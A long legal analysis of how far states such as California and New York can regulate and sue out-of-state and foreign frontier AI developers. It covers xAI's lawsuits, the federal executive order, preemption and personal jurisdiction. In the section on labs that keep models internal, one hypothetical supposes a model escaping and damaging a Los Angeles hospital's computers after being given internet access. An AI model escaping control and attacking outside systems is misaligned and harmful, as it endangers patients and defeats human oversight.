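On 14 May Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described xAI's suit as continuing in October. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot unless its replacement harms the challenger in a similar way. To get a ruling on extraterritoriality, xAI would probably have to amend its complaint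 and show that the new law has the same defect. The agreement and the repeal may reflect pressure from the lawsuit, but other developers cannot cite them as precedent.

### Cases about free speech

xAI's other two lawsuits against states do not depend on territory. One concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of the data they used for training. The law has a simple territorial link, because it covers systems that a developer makes publicly available to Californians. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, with no Commerce Clause claim among them.

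In early March 2026, US District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law, while xAI's case against it continued. He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts worry a ruling for xAI could undermine AI transparency laws across the country.

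Their concern depends on how strictly courts should review laws that require companies to disclose information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements, with only light review by the courts. In its Colorado complaint, xAI argued that this lighter review applies only to misleading advertising, and that an assessment of a model's risks is too subjective to count as purely factual. If the Ninth Circuit accepted similar arguments in the AB 2013 appeal, courts would probably have to apply a more demanding test to many of SB 53's duties too.

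The climate ruling suggests that the duty to predict whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe would be most at risk, because it is closer to the financial risk reports required by SB 261, which the Ninth Circuit blocked. Reporting a model's release date or the theft of its weights is more like reporting a company's own emissions. California could answer that SB 53 lets developers describe their own methods in their own words, and that the summaries of risk from internal use go to a state agency rather than the public. Both points make SB 53 easier to defend than SB 261, though the published framework would still be vulnerable.

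A successful First Amendment challenge to a state's AI law would help US developers outside the state as much as those inside it. Developers abroad might find it harder to bring one, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer with no American operations might therefore have to rely on territorial arguments, or wait for an American company to get the law struck down for everyone.

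The Minnesota case concerns a different kind of law. Since 1 August 2026, the state has barred anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. The maximum penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists only First Amendment claims.

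Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the law was enacted to sue. He also found no irreparable harm and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction, putting the law on hold for now, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

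xAI did not bring a Commerce Clause claim, even though the Eighth Circuit has been unusually receptive to such claims, as its decisions on bullion and drug prices show. xAI may have considered free speech its stronger argument. Courts review restrictions on the content of speech very strictly, while a company challenging an even-handed law under the Commerce Clause has to prove much more.

Frank's decision also matters to anyone who wants to stop the RAISE Act before it takes effect. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, so a developer that asked for emergency relief in late December would have waited about nine months. The Eighth Circuit's order shows that a delay does not always defeat such a request, but its decisions do not bind judges in New York.

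### Lawsuits that seek to stop development

Even without a frontier AI law, a state can try to control a developer in another state. Florida has sued OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, and asked a court to stop the company from developing AI. Such an order would affect work in other states far more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act does, because neither act stops a developer from training models.

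Florida would face the same constitutional limits if it relied on a judge's order instead of a statute. In *BMW v. Gore*, the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict under state law as an exercise of state power, subject to the same limits as legislation. Florida could reasonably ask a court to stop OpenAI from misleading Floridians or selling them a dangerous product. A request to halt OpenAI's training in other states is much harder to justify, particularly for a model nobody in Florida can use.

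In November 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, similarly asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups argue that the companies cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm.

The California suit raises fewer territorial problems than Florida's because most of the defendants have their headquarters in California. A California judge who stopped a company from making risky decisions at its offices there would be regulating local conduct, even if the computers were in Tennessee. The groups still have to persuade the judge that existing law allows such a drastic remedy, which is harder because the California legislature considered how to regulate these companies in 2025 and chose to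 require disclosure instead of imposing a ban.

### The executive order and its limits

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. In the order, he complained that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders, impinging on interstate commerce". He directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with the policy. BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026. In her memo, she told it to challenge state laws on grounds including that they "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce".

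The order does not suspend SB 53 or any other state law. *Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a federal statute, a treaty, the Constitution or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. The order is none of these, so SB 53's exception for federal preemption does not apply. A president can tell federal lawyers which cases to bring, but a judge decides whether a state law is valid. Developers who stopped complying because of the order would still risk a fine.

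The Justice Department has made little reported use of the commerce argument. In the Colorado case, it attacked an exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department claimed that the state had authorized unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. A federal civil rights statute lets the Attorney General join private lawsuits about equal protection, which may partly explain why the department chose this argument.

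The Justice Department filed a statement in the Minnesota case on 18 August. It argued that the state's ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no position on whether the judge should grant an injunction (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

The order also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado's was the only state AI law that the order singled out. A federal proposal cited it again as an example in July 2026, after its repeal (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

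If the task force sues California or New York, it will face the same precedents as a private developer. Federal disapproval does not make a lawful state rule extraterritorial. But a judge might give some weight to federal evidence about the burden on the national market.

### What Congress could change

Congress can settle much of this dispute. It can displace state frontier AI laws under its power over interstate commerce, without showing that they discriminate or impose excessive burdens. It can also permit state regulation that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it cannot exempt states from due process requirements.

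Congress has done neither so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for uniform national rules, which suggests that the executive order cannot displace state laws on its own.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft AI bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

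The effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act would depend on how courts read "targeting the development". The safety framework requirement would be an obvious candidate for preemption, because it covers how a developer tests its models and secures their weights. SB 53's duties for companies that train a model but never release it would be another. California could argue that the transparency report requirement regulates deployment, because deploying a model triggers it, and that the ban on misleading statements regulates what companies tell the public, whatever they are developing.

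On that reading, the draft would suspend the state duties that reach furthest into other states and leave in place those most clearly connected to local users. A developer would argue for a broader reading, under which any rule that applies only to companies training large models targets development. The acts' computing threshold gives that argument some support because it measures the computing power used in training.

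Replacing the state duties with federal ones would also remove most of the territorial problem. Congress can regulate an AI lab in Texas whether or not it has customers in California, and can use its power over foreign commerce to set conditions for foreign companies that sell to Americans. Federal officials would still need a way to enforce those conditions against a company with no staff or property in the United States.

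No such bill had passed by 12 November, when Swenson reported that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November elections, have stressed the need to regulate AI. They may prefer a federal law that sets minimum duties and lets states add their own, in which case the dispute over state power would continue.

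## When can a state's courts hear a case against a developer from another state?

A state's law can validly cover an AI developer even if the state's courts have no power over that developer. If California's Attorney General sued a Texas laboratory for violating SB 53, the laboratory could first ask the court to dismiss the case for lack of *personal jurisdiction*, a court's power over a particular defendant. The court has that power only if a state statute grants it and the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment permits it. A company can give up this objection by agreeing to be sued in the state or by defending the case without raising it.

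The rules are much the same whether a state or an injured person is suing. The modern rules come from *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), in which Washington State tried to collect unemployment contributions from a St. Louis company that had salesmen in the state but no office there. The Supreme Court let Washington's courts hear the case because the company did steady business in the state and the debt arose from that business.

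An Attorney General would probably file an SB 53 or RAISE Act case in state court. Federal courts can hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen for this purpose. The state judge would still have to follow the US Supreme Court's decisions on due process.

### Where a developer is at home

A court with *general jurisdiction* over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. Few states have this power over any one company. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a U.S. Supreme Court case, 22 residents of Argentina had sued Daimler, the German maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, in California. They alleged that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers. None of the alleged events took place in California, but another Daimler subsidiary was the largest supplier of luxury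 cars there, and its California sales were 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales.

The Court held that Daimler's business in California did not make it "at home" there. A company is normally at home only in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business, usually its headquarters. The Court left room for exceptional cases, such as that of a Philippine mining company whose president ran it from Ohio during the Japanese occupation.

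California's courts therefore have general jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic, headquartered in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View, and Meta in Menlo Park. They can hear a claim against any of these companies, even about a model it trained in another state and never released. xAI also described itself as based in California when it sued Colorado. Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in Washington State, so California's courts would need another basis for jurisdiction over them. A laboratory incorporated in Delaware could escape California's general jurisdiction by moving its headquarters to Austin, though it could still face suits over its business in California.

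New York is in a weaker position because none of these developers has its headquarters there. Google is not at home in the state, even though it employs thousands of people in New York City. New York's courts could hear any RAISE Act claim against IBM, which has its headquarters in Armonk, if IBM trained a frontier model. To sue the leading laboratories in its own courts, New York has to rely on their dealings with the state or on their consent.

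### A laboratory that sells in the state

*Specific jurisdiction* can cover companies that are not at home in a state. The company must have chosen to deal with the state, the claim must "arise out of or relate to" those dealings, and it must be reasonable to make the company defend itself there.

The most useful recent decision is *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered two car accidents. A woman died near her home in Montana when a tire on her Ford Explorer failed, and a passenger in a Crown Victoria suffered brain damage in Minnesota when his air bag did not deploy. Ford had designed the cars in Michigan, built them in Kentucky and Canada, and first sold them in Washington and North Dakota. Later owners had brought them to Montana and Minnesota. Ford argued that its business in those two states had not caused the claims.

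All eight justices who took part ruled against Ford. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, explained that a claim can relate to a company's business in a state without resulting from it. Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models for years in Montana, where it had 36 dealerships, and Minnesota, where it had 84. The victims lived in those states and the accidents happened there.

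Suppose a Texas laboratory has 40,000 Californian subscribers who each pay $20 a month, for a total of $9.6 million a year, and a similar business in New York. It also sells companies in both states access to its model through an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to their own software. The laboratory has deliberately entered both markets. It makes contracts with people there, charges them every month and keeps providing the service.

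In *Ford*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide how its rules apply to internet sales. It gave the example of a retired man in Maine who carves decoys and sells them online, but declined to say whether he could be sued wherever a decoy caused harm. The laboratory is much closer to Ford than to the decoy carver because it has thousands of continuing customers and knows where they are. It can also stop selling in a state if it does not want to risk a lawsuit there.

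Jurisdiction is harder to judge when a developer sells through another company. In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Oklahoma courts could not hear a suit against a New York car dealer just because a customer's car caught fire in Oklahoma. The Court contrasted the dealer with Audi and Volkswagen, which served a national market "directly or indirectly". A developer that licenses its model to a Virginia cloud company for resale across the country resembles Audi, but it is closer to the dealer if its contract forbids sales in New York and the cloud company makes them anyway.

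The requirement that jurisdiction be reasonable would rarely protect a large frontier developer. Courts consider the burden on the defendant, the state's interest in the case and whether another court could handle it better. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers in Sacramento or Albany. In *Ford*, Kagan recognized states' interest in "enforcing their own safety regulations", as the Attorney General would be doing. Texas courts would probably refuse to impose a California civil penalty, since states do not ordinarily enforce one another's penal laws.

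### Does an unpublished framework relate to the sales?

If the Texas laboratory sold a model without publishing a transparency report, the claim would be directly connected to its sales, because making the model available triggers the duty to report. The connection is less obvious if the laboratory never published a safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish one whether or not they have customers.

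The laboratory could argue that it would have committed the same violation even if it had never sold a subscription in California. Ford made almost the same argument about its cars, and the Court rejected it as another way of demanding a causal link. The laboratory could respond that the accidents in *Ford* injured residents on local roads, while a missing document has not hurt anyone. It could also cite Kagan's warning that the words "relate to" have "real limits".

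The Supreme Court applied those limits in *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), in which people from other states sued a drug company in California over the blood thinner Plavix. The company sold Plavix in California, but these plaintiffs had not bought it, taken it or been harmed by it there. The Court held that California's courts could not hear their claims, even though they could hear identical claims from Californians.

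California's answer should usually succeed when the missing framework covers the model on sale. Californians were using a product without the public information that the act required about it. Unlike the Plavix plaintiffs, the state would be suing over its own market. In *Ford*, the Court reasoned that a company that benefits from a state's laws when it sells cars there takes on an obligation to make those cars safe. A duty to explain how a company manages a model's dangers is a lesser form of that obligation.

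*Snowney v. Harrah's Entertainment* (2005), a California Supreme Court decision, also supports the argument for jurisdiction because it concerned missing information. A Californian sued Nevada hotels for not telling guests about an energy surcharge. The hotels had advertised in California and taken reservations from Californians through their website. The court allowed the suit because the complaint was directly about what the hotels had and had not said in their promotions. The precedent fits imperfectly because a safety framework is not an advertisement, but it shows that a failure to disclose something can relate to sales in the state.

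The strength of the connection would vary with the violation:

| Alleged violation by the Texas laboratory | Connection with its sales in the state | Case for jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| No transparency report for a model on sale | Making the model available triggers the duty | Strong |
| False safety statement to customers | Customers in the state receive it | Strong |
| No published framework | The framework should cover the model on sale | Good, but untested |
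| Breaking its framework while training a model it later sells | Same model, but the conduct took place in Texas | Arguable |
| No risk summary for a model it never releases | The sales involve a different model | Weak |

The last row resembles a situation the *Ford* majority expressly left open, where a company markets a car model only in another state or region. A laboratory that sells an older AI model to Californians and keeps a newer, unreleased one in Texas would argue that the newer model has no market in California. California could answer that the two models share staff, safety procedures and perhaps training data, and that customers care how the company handles its most dangerous system. California's argument would be stronger if the newer model had helped to train the one on sale.

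The RAISE Act reduces this problem for New York, because each model needs its own connection with the state. If that connection is the laboratory's own sales, the claim almost automatically relates to those sales. But if the only connection is a stranger running a copy of the model in Albany, the laboratory has not chosen to deal with New York. The act might then cover the laboratory even though New York's courts have no power over it.

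### The Shopify decision

The Texas laboratory might argue that it treats customers the same in every state and has not aimed its business at California. The Ninth Circuit rejected that kind of argument in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). While in California, Brandon Briskin used his phone to buy clothing from a shop that took payments through Shopify's software. He alleged that Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, secretly tracked his location, collected data about his payments and behavior, and built a profile of him.

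A federal judge in California dismissed Briskin's case against Shopify in May 2022, and three appeals judges upheld the dismissal in November 2023. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, Shopify did not sell products directly and had no physical presence in California. An enlarged panel of appeals judges reversed the dismissal by ten votes to one in April 2025. Thirty states and the District of Columbia had supported Briskin, arguing that they needed to be able to enforce their consumer laws against online companies.

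The judges asked whether Shopify had expressly aimed its conduct at California, whether the claims arose from that conduct and whether it was fair to make Shopify defend itself there. They answered yes to all three, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases*. They overruled earlier decisions that had required "differential targeting", which meant treating California differently from other states. Public Citizen, which helped represent Briskin, explains in *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* that it was enough that Shopify had chosen its contacts with the state and that they were not random or isolated.

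The majority worried that if a company could be sued only in states it had singled out, a business operating in all fifty states might not be subject to specific jurisdiction anywhere. Judge Consuelo Callahan, the only dissenter, thought Shopify had not chosen California. Its software would have done the same thing to Briskin's phone in any other state, so in her view California was involved only because Briskin happened to be there.

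*Walden v. Fiore* (2014) strongly supports Callahan's position. In that case, a police officer at Atlanta's airport seized money from two travelers on their way home to Nevada. They could not sue him in Nevada, even though they felt the loss there, because he had done nothing in the state. The majority's best answer is that Shopify did act in California when it took data from a phone there. It concluded that this counted even though Shopify's "entry into the state of California is by electronic means", as quoted in Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025).

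Eric Goldman, a law professor and critic of the decision, included it in his 2025 internet law casebook and called it "absolutely unteachable" after first trying to teach it. In *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, he lists questions he could not answer for his students, including how Shopify knew that users' browsers were in California and how it could avoid the state's courts. These questions matter because companies are supposed to be able to predict where they might be sued and change their conduct to avoid it. The questions are easier to answer for a laboratory that bills its customers.

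*Briskin* binds federal trial courts in California and the eight other states of the Ninth Circuit, but not the state judge who would probably hear an SB 53 case. It would help California show that a nationwide AI service deals with the state. It would help less with the missing framework, because Briskin sued over the act that connected Shopify with California, which was taking data from his phone there, and a developer's failure to publish a framework involves no such act.

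### Two long-arm statutes

A state's *long-arm statute* specifies which out-of-state defendants its courts may hear cases against. California's lets its courts exercise jurisdiction "on any basis not inconsistent with the Constitution" of the state or the United States, so a California judge deciding whether the court has jurisdiction only has to determine whether those constitutions allow it.

New York's statute, section 302 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR), instead lists acts that can bring an outsider before the state's courts:

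- doing business in New York, or contracting anywhere to supply goods or services there
- committing a tort, or civil wrong, in New York
- committing a tort elsewhere that injures a person or property in New York, if the defendant also has certain business ties or revenue
- owning, using or possessing real estate in New York

The two items about torts exclude defamation. The claim must arise from an act on the list, and a court must then check that due process also allows the case.

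The first item should cover the Texas laboratory, because a subscription for a customer in Buffalo is a contract to supply a service in New York. The items about torts are less useful to the Attorney General, because failing to publish a framework breaches a statute rather than being a traditional tort, and it may not have injured anyone.

In *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), New York's highest court read the words "arising from" broadly, though they look narrower than the constitutional test, which also covers claims that merely relate to a company's dealings. The court required only an "articulable nexus" between the business in New York and the claim, even if the business did not cause the claim. A claim over a missing report about a model on sale in New York should meet that standard. A claim about a model that only people unconnected to the developer had brought into the state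 might not fit anything on the list.

### Can registration or a filing count as consent?

A state's courts can hear a case against an outside company that has agreed to be sued there, whatever the company's dealings with the state. Most states require outside companies to register before doing certain kinds of business, and some treat registration as consent to any lawsuit. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's version against a due process challenge. Robert Mallory, a mechanic, had worked for Norfolk Southern in Ohio and Virginia and blamed the work for his cancer. He sued in Pennsylvania, although he no longer lived there and the company had its headquarters in Virginia.

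Norfolk Southern had been registered in Pennsylvania since 1998, and the state's law expressly gave its courts general jurisdiction over registered companies. Five justices held that this was enough. They relied on a 1917 decision about an insurance company that had agreed to accept legal papers in Missouri. The law did not have to use the word "consent", but the Court did not decide which other registration laws would be enough.

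The ruling may be vulnerable because Justice Samuel Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, suggested that Pennsylvania's law might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a question the Court had not agreed to decide. *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that Alito and the four dissenters all objected to the law's effect on relations between states. A consent law limited to claims about business in the state would be safer, because it would not bring in disputes unconnected to the state.

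New York requires registration but does not treat it as consent to every lawsuit. *Aybar v Aybar* (2021) arose from a crash in Virginia, where a New Yorker's Ford Explorer overturned after a tire allegedly failed, killing three passengers. The survivors and the families of the dead sued Ford and Goodyear in Queens. Both companies had registered in New York and appointed an agent to receive legal papers. The New York Court of Appeals held that they had agreed only to accept those papers in New York, and it refused to read a broader consent into the statute. The vote was five to two, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Court of Appeals Rules on Jurisdiction over Foreign Corporations Doing Business*.

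The US Supreme Court's decision in *Mallory* allows a state to treat registration as consent to general jurisdiction. It did not overturn *Aybar*, because the New York court had relied only on New York law in finding that the state's legislature had not done this. California's courts have also refused to treat registration alone as consent to general jurisdiction, for example in *Thomson v. Anderson* (2003).

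New York's legislature has repeatedly tried to change the rule. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (2025) would have treated an outside company's application to do business in the state as "consent to the jurisdiction of the courts". Residents, New York businesses and outside companies authorized to operate there could have relied on that consent. The bill did not mention the Attorney General, who would have had to argue that a case seeking penalties was brought "on behalf of" residents. Governor Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025, after vetoing related bills in 2021 and 2023, according to Phillips Lytle's *Bills Affecting New York State Limited Liability Company and Other Business Laws* (2025).

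In Illinois, by contrast, Governor Pritzker signed similar legislation in 2025 despite opposition from businesses, Legal Newsline reports. But the Illinois law covers only claims about exposure to toxic substances, so it does not help the state enforce its frontier AI act.

New York could argue, though weakly, that a large developer consents to general jurisdiction when it files the disclosure statement required by section 1428 of the RAISE Act. As in Pennsylvania, a company has to file before it can do certain things in the state, and *Mallory* does not require particular wording. But section 1428 does not mention lawsuits or courts, and the contacts a developer must provide are only for official inquiries. In *Aybar*, Ford and Goodyear had gone further by appointing agents to receive legal papers, and even that did not count as consent.

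The timing also counts against the argument. Hochul signed the RAISE Act amendment in March 2026, about three months after vetoing an express consent law for the third time. She and the legislature are unlikely to have then created a similar rule for AI companies without mentioning it.

The supervising office could not easily fix this by adding a consent clause to its form, because Section 1428 lets the office decide what information a statement must contain, and a promise to accept lawsuits is not information. The legislature could write a consent clause limited to claims under the RAISE Act. That clause would probably be valid under *Mallory* and avoid much of Alito's objection, because the claims would concern models with a connection to New York.

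Even without consent, a filing would be useful evidence, because a company that has filed would struggle to deny that it deals with New York. A penalty for giving false information in the statement would also arise directly from an act aimed at the state. If a company refuses to file, New York has neither its consent nor that evidence.

### The laboratory that keeps its model to itself

SB 53's text covers developers with few ties to California, and the state's courts have the weakest basis for jurisdiction over them. A Texas laboratory that uses its frontier model only internally, for example, is not at home in California and has not entered the market there. California would have to sue it for failing to publish documents or send them to the state.

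*Walden* makes it very difficult for California to treat a missing report as the laboratory's contact with the state. The defendant in that case, an Atlanta police officer, could not be sued in Nevada partly because he had never "sent anything or anyone" there, and the laboratory's violation would be its failure to send the report.

The laboratory would be easier to sue if it tried to comply. Suppose it lied about a dangerous test result in a summary it sent to California's Office of Emergency Services. A claim about that false statement would relate directly to the laboratory's own conduct toward the state. A careful lawyer might therefore advise the laboratory either to file accurately or not to file at all.

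California could look for other connections. The laboratory may have bought its chips from Nvidia, which is based in Santa Clara. But in *Helicopteros Nacionales de Colombia v. Hall* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a Colombian company's purchases of helicopters and pilot training in Texas did not let Texas courts hear an unrelated claim about a crash in Peru. California would have to show that a missing risk summary relates to buying chips, which would be difficult. A safety researcher who tested the model from her home in Oakland would be a much stronger connection, especially if the claim were that the laboratory had ignored her results.

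Actual harm in California would not necessarily allow its courts to hear the case. Even if the model escaped and damaged a hospital's computers in Los Angeles, *Walden* would require the laboratory itself to have formed a connection with the state. Courts have not settled whether an AI system's unauthorized actions count as its developer's conduct for this purpose. California would have a stronger case if the laboratory had given the model internet access knowing that it might attack outside computers, but the laboratory still would not have chosen California as the target.

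The laboratory might prefer to sue first, in Texas, but a Texas federal court would need personal jurisdiction over California's Attorney General. In *Defense Distributed v. Grewal* (2020), the Fifth Circuit let a Texas company that published files for 3D-printed guns sue New Jersey's Attorney General in Texas, after he had sent it a letter demanding that it stop publishing them. A similar letter from California's Attorney General could let the laboratory challenge SB 53 in Texas.

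If California sued and the laboratory ignored the case, a judge could enter a default judgment against it. California would then have to collect in Texas, whose courts have to honor another state's judgment only if the court that issued it had jurisdiction. The laboratory could contest jurisdiction in Texas, but if it lost, it could no longer argue that SB 53 did not apply to it.

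## Can a foreign developer with American users be sued and made to pay?

Courts apply almost the same jurisdiction rules to a developer abroad as to the Texas laboratory, so a company that knowingly bills thousands of people in a state can usually be sued there over what it sells them. The harder problems are serving the lawsuit in another country, answering a possible objection that the state is interfering in foreign relations, and collecting a fine, which the courts of the developer's home country will probably refuse to enforce.

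Suppose a laboratory in Paris and another in Shanghai are both large frontier developers. Each trains its models at home and sells chatbot subscriptions, a phone app and API access in the United States. Each has 100,000 American subscribers who pay $20 a month, which brings in $24 million a year. If subscribers are spread across the states in proportion to population, each laboratory has about 12,000 in California and just under 6,000 in New York.

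### The burden of a foreign court

Specific jurisdiction has to be reasonable, and this requirement matters more when the defendant is foreign. The leading case began with a motorcycle crash in California in 1978 that severely injured Gary Zurcher and killed his wife. He blamed a defective tire and sued several companies, including Cheng Shin, the Taiwanese maker of the inner tube. Cheng Shin then sought reimbursement from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. Zurcher settled, so the only dispute left in the California court was Cheng Shin's claim against Asahi.

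In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California could not make Asahi defend the claim against it there. Eight justices agreed that requiring this would be unreasonable. They gave significant weight to the "unique burdens" of defending a case in a foreign legal system, and told judges to consider other nations' policies and the federal government's interest in foreign relations.

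*Asahi* is unlikely to help either laboratory much. California's highest court had justified hearing that case as a way to make foreign manufacturers comply with the state's safety standards, but the US Supreme Court replied that the remaining dispute was mainly about reimbursement. A suit under SB 53 would be about safety standards, and the state itself would be the plaintiff. The Supreme Court also accepted that a state's interests often justify even serious burdens on a foreign company that has enough contacts with the state.

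The justices could not agree on whether Asahi had enough contact with California. It sold Cheng Shin at least 100,000 valves a year, allegedly knowing that some would reach the state. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, wanted further conduct aimed at California, such as advertising or regularly advising customers there. Justice William Brennan, also writing for four, thought regular sales there and Asahi's knowledge of them were enough. Justice John Paul Stevens would have considered the volume, value and "hazardous character" of the goods.

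The Paris laboratory would probably meet all three tests, because it sells directly to Californians and keeps serving them. If it sold only through a cloud company in Virginia, it would have a better defense under O'Connor's test. Stevens's test would be a problem for any frontier developer, since it considers how hazardous a product is and the states regulate these models because of their hazards.

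### Contacts with one state or the whole country

In *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011), six U.S. Supreme Court justices decided that New Jersey's courts could not hear Robert Nicastro's claim against J. McIntyre, a British manufacturer. Nicastro had injured his hand at work in New Jersey while using one of McIntyre's metal-shearing machines. An independent distributor sold the machines to American buyers. McIntyre's representatives attended trade shows in cities such as Chicago and San Francisco, but never in New Jersey. At most four of the machines, and perhaps only one, ended up in the state.

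Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, required conduct aimed at New Jersey itself. On his view, a foreign company could have enough contacts with the United States as a whole to face suit in a federal court, but not with any single state. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, relied only on earlier decisions holding that a single isolated sale was not enough. He objected that Kennedy's test left unclear what happens when a company "targets the world by selling products from its Web site". The three dissenters thought a manufacturer that wanted to sell anywhere in America should not escape a state's courts by using a distributor.

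Lower courts usually treat Breyer's opinion as controlling because it supports the result on narrower grounds. The opinion is unlikely to block a suit over 12,000 Californian subscriptions, especially after the *Briskin* decision on online businesses. It gives more protection to a developer with few customers. If the Shanghai laboratory sold API access to 30 American companies and only one, a small customer, was in New York, the state could not strengthen its case by counting the other 29.

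Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(2), which lets federal courts count a defendant's contacts with the whole country, does not cover claims under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those are state laws and the rule applies only to claims that arise under federal law. The rule also requires that no state's courts could hear the case and that jurisdiction would be constitutional. An Attorney General would probably be in state court anyway, where the rule does not apply.

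The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) widened the gap between federal and state power. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority under a federal antiterrorism law. Congress had provided that the two organizations would be treated as consenting to such suits if they made certain payments connected with attacks or conducted certain activities in the United States. The Court upheld that provision, holding that the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government, allows a more flexible test for jurisdiction than the Fourteenth, which limits the states, because only the federal government has nationwide and extraterritorial authority.

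*Fuld* changed almost nothing for state-law claims. State courts still have to apply the Fourteenth Amendment, and federal courts ordinarily follow the jurisdictional limits of the state where they sit. So California could not copy the antiterrorism provision by declaring that every developer with American users consents to suit there.

After *Fuld v. PLO*, Congress has more room to write a federal AI law that reaches foreign developers through their contacts with the United States as a whole, but the Supreme Court did not say how much more. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Fuld v. PLO*, the Court's reasoning still looks much like the original *International Shoe* test, because it asked for a meaningful link between the claim, the defendant's conduct and the country.

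### Foreign commerce and foreign relations

A foreign developer can raise constitutional objections that the Texas laboratory cannot. Courts review state burdens on foreign commerce more strictly than burdens on trade between states, because the country needs to "speak with one voice" when regulating foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down local property taxes on Japanese shipping containers because Japan already taxed the containers in full and might have retaliated against American shippers.

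The states would rely on *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). California taxed multinational companies on a share of their worldwide income, so Barclays, a British bank, had to account for its operations in every country. The Supreme Court upheld the tax, although Barclays objected to the cost of compliance and foreign governments protested. It reasoned that Congress had known of the method and had not banned it, and that executive branch objections without the force of law could not invalidate it.

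SB 53 is much closer to *Barclays* than to *Japan Line*. It counts worldwide revenue, requires documents, applies the same rules to American and foreign companies, and creates nothing like double taxation. President Trump's 2025 executive order against state AI laws would probably not change the result, for the reason the Court gave in *Barclays*.

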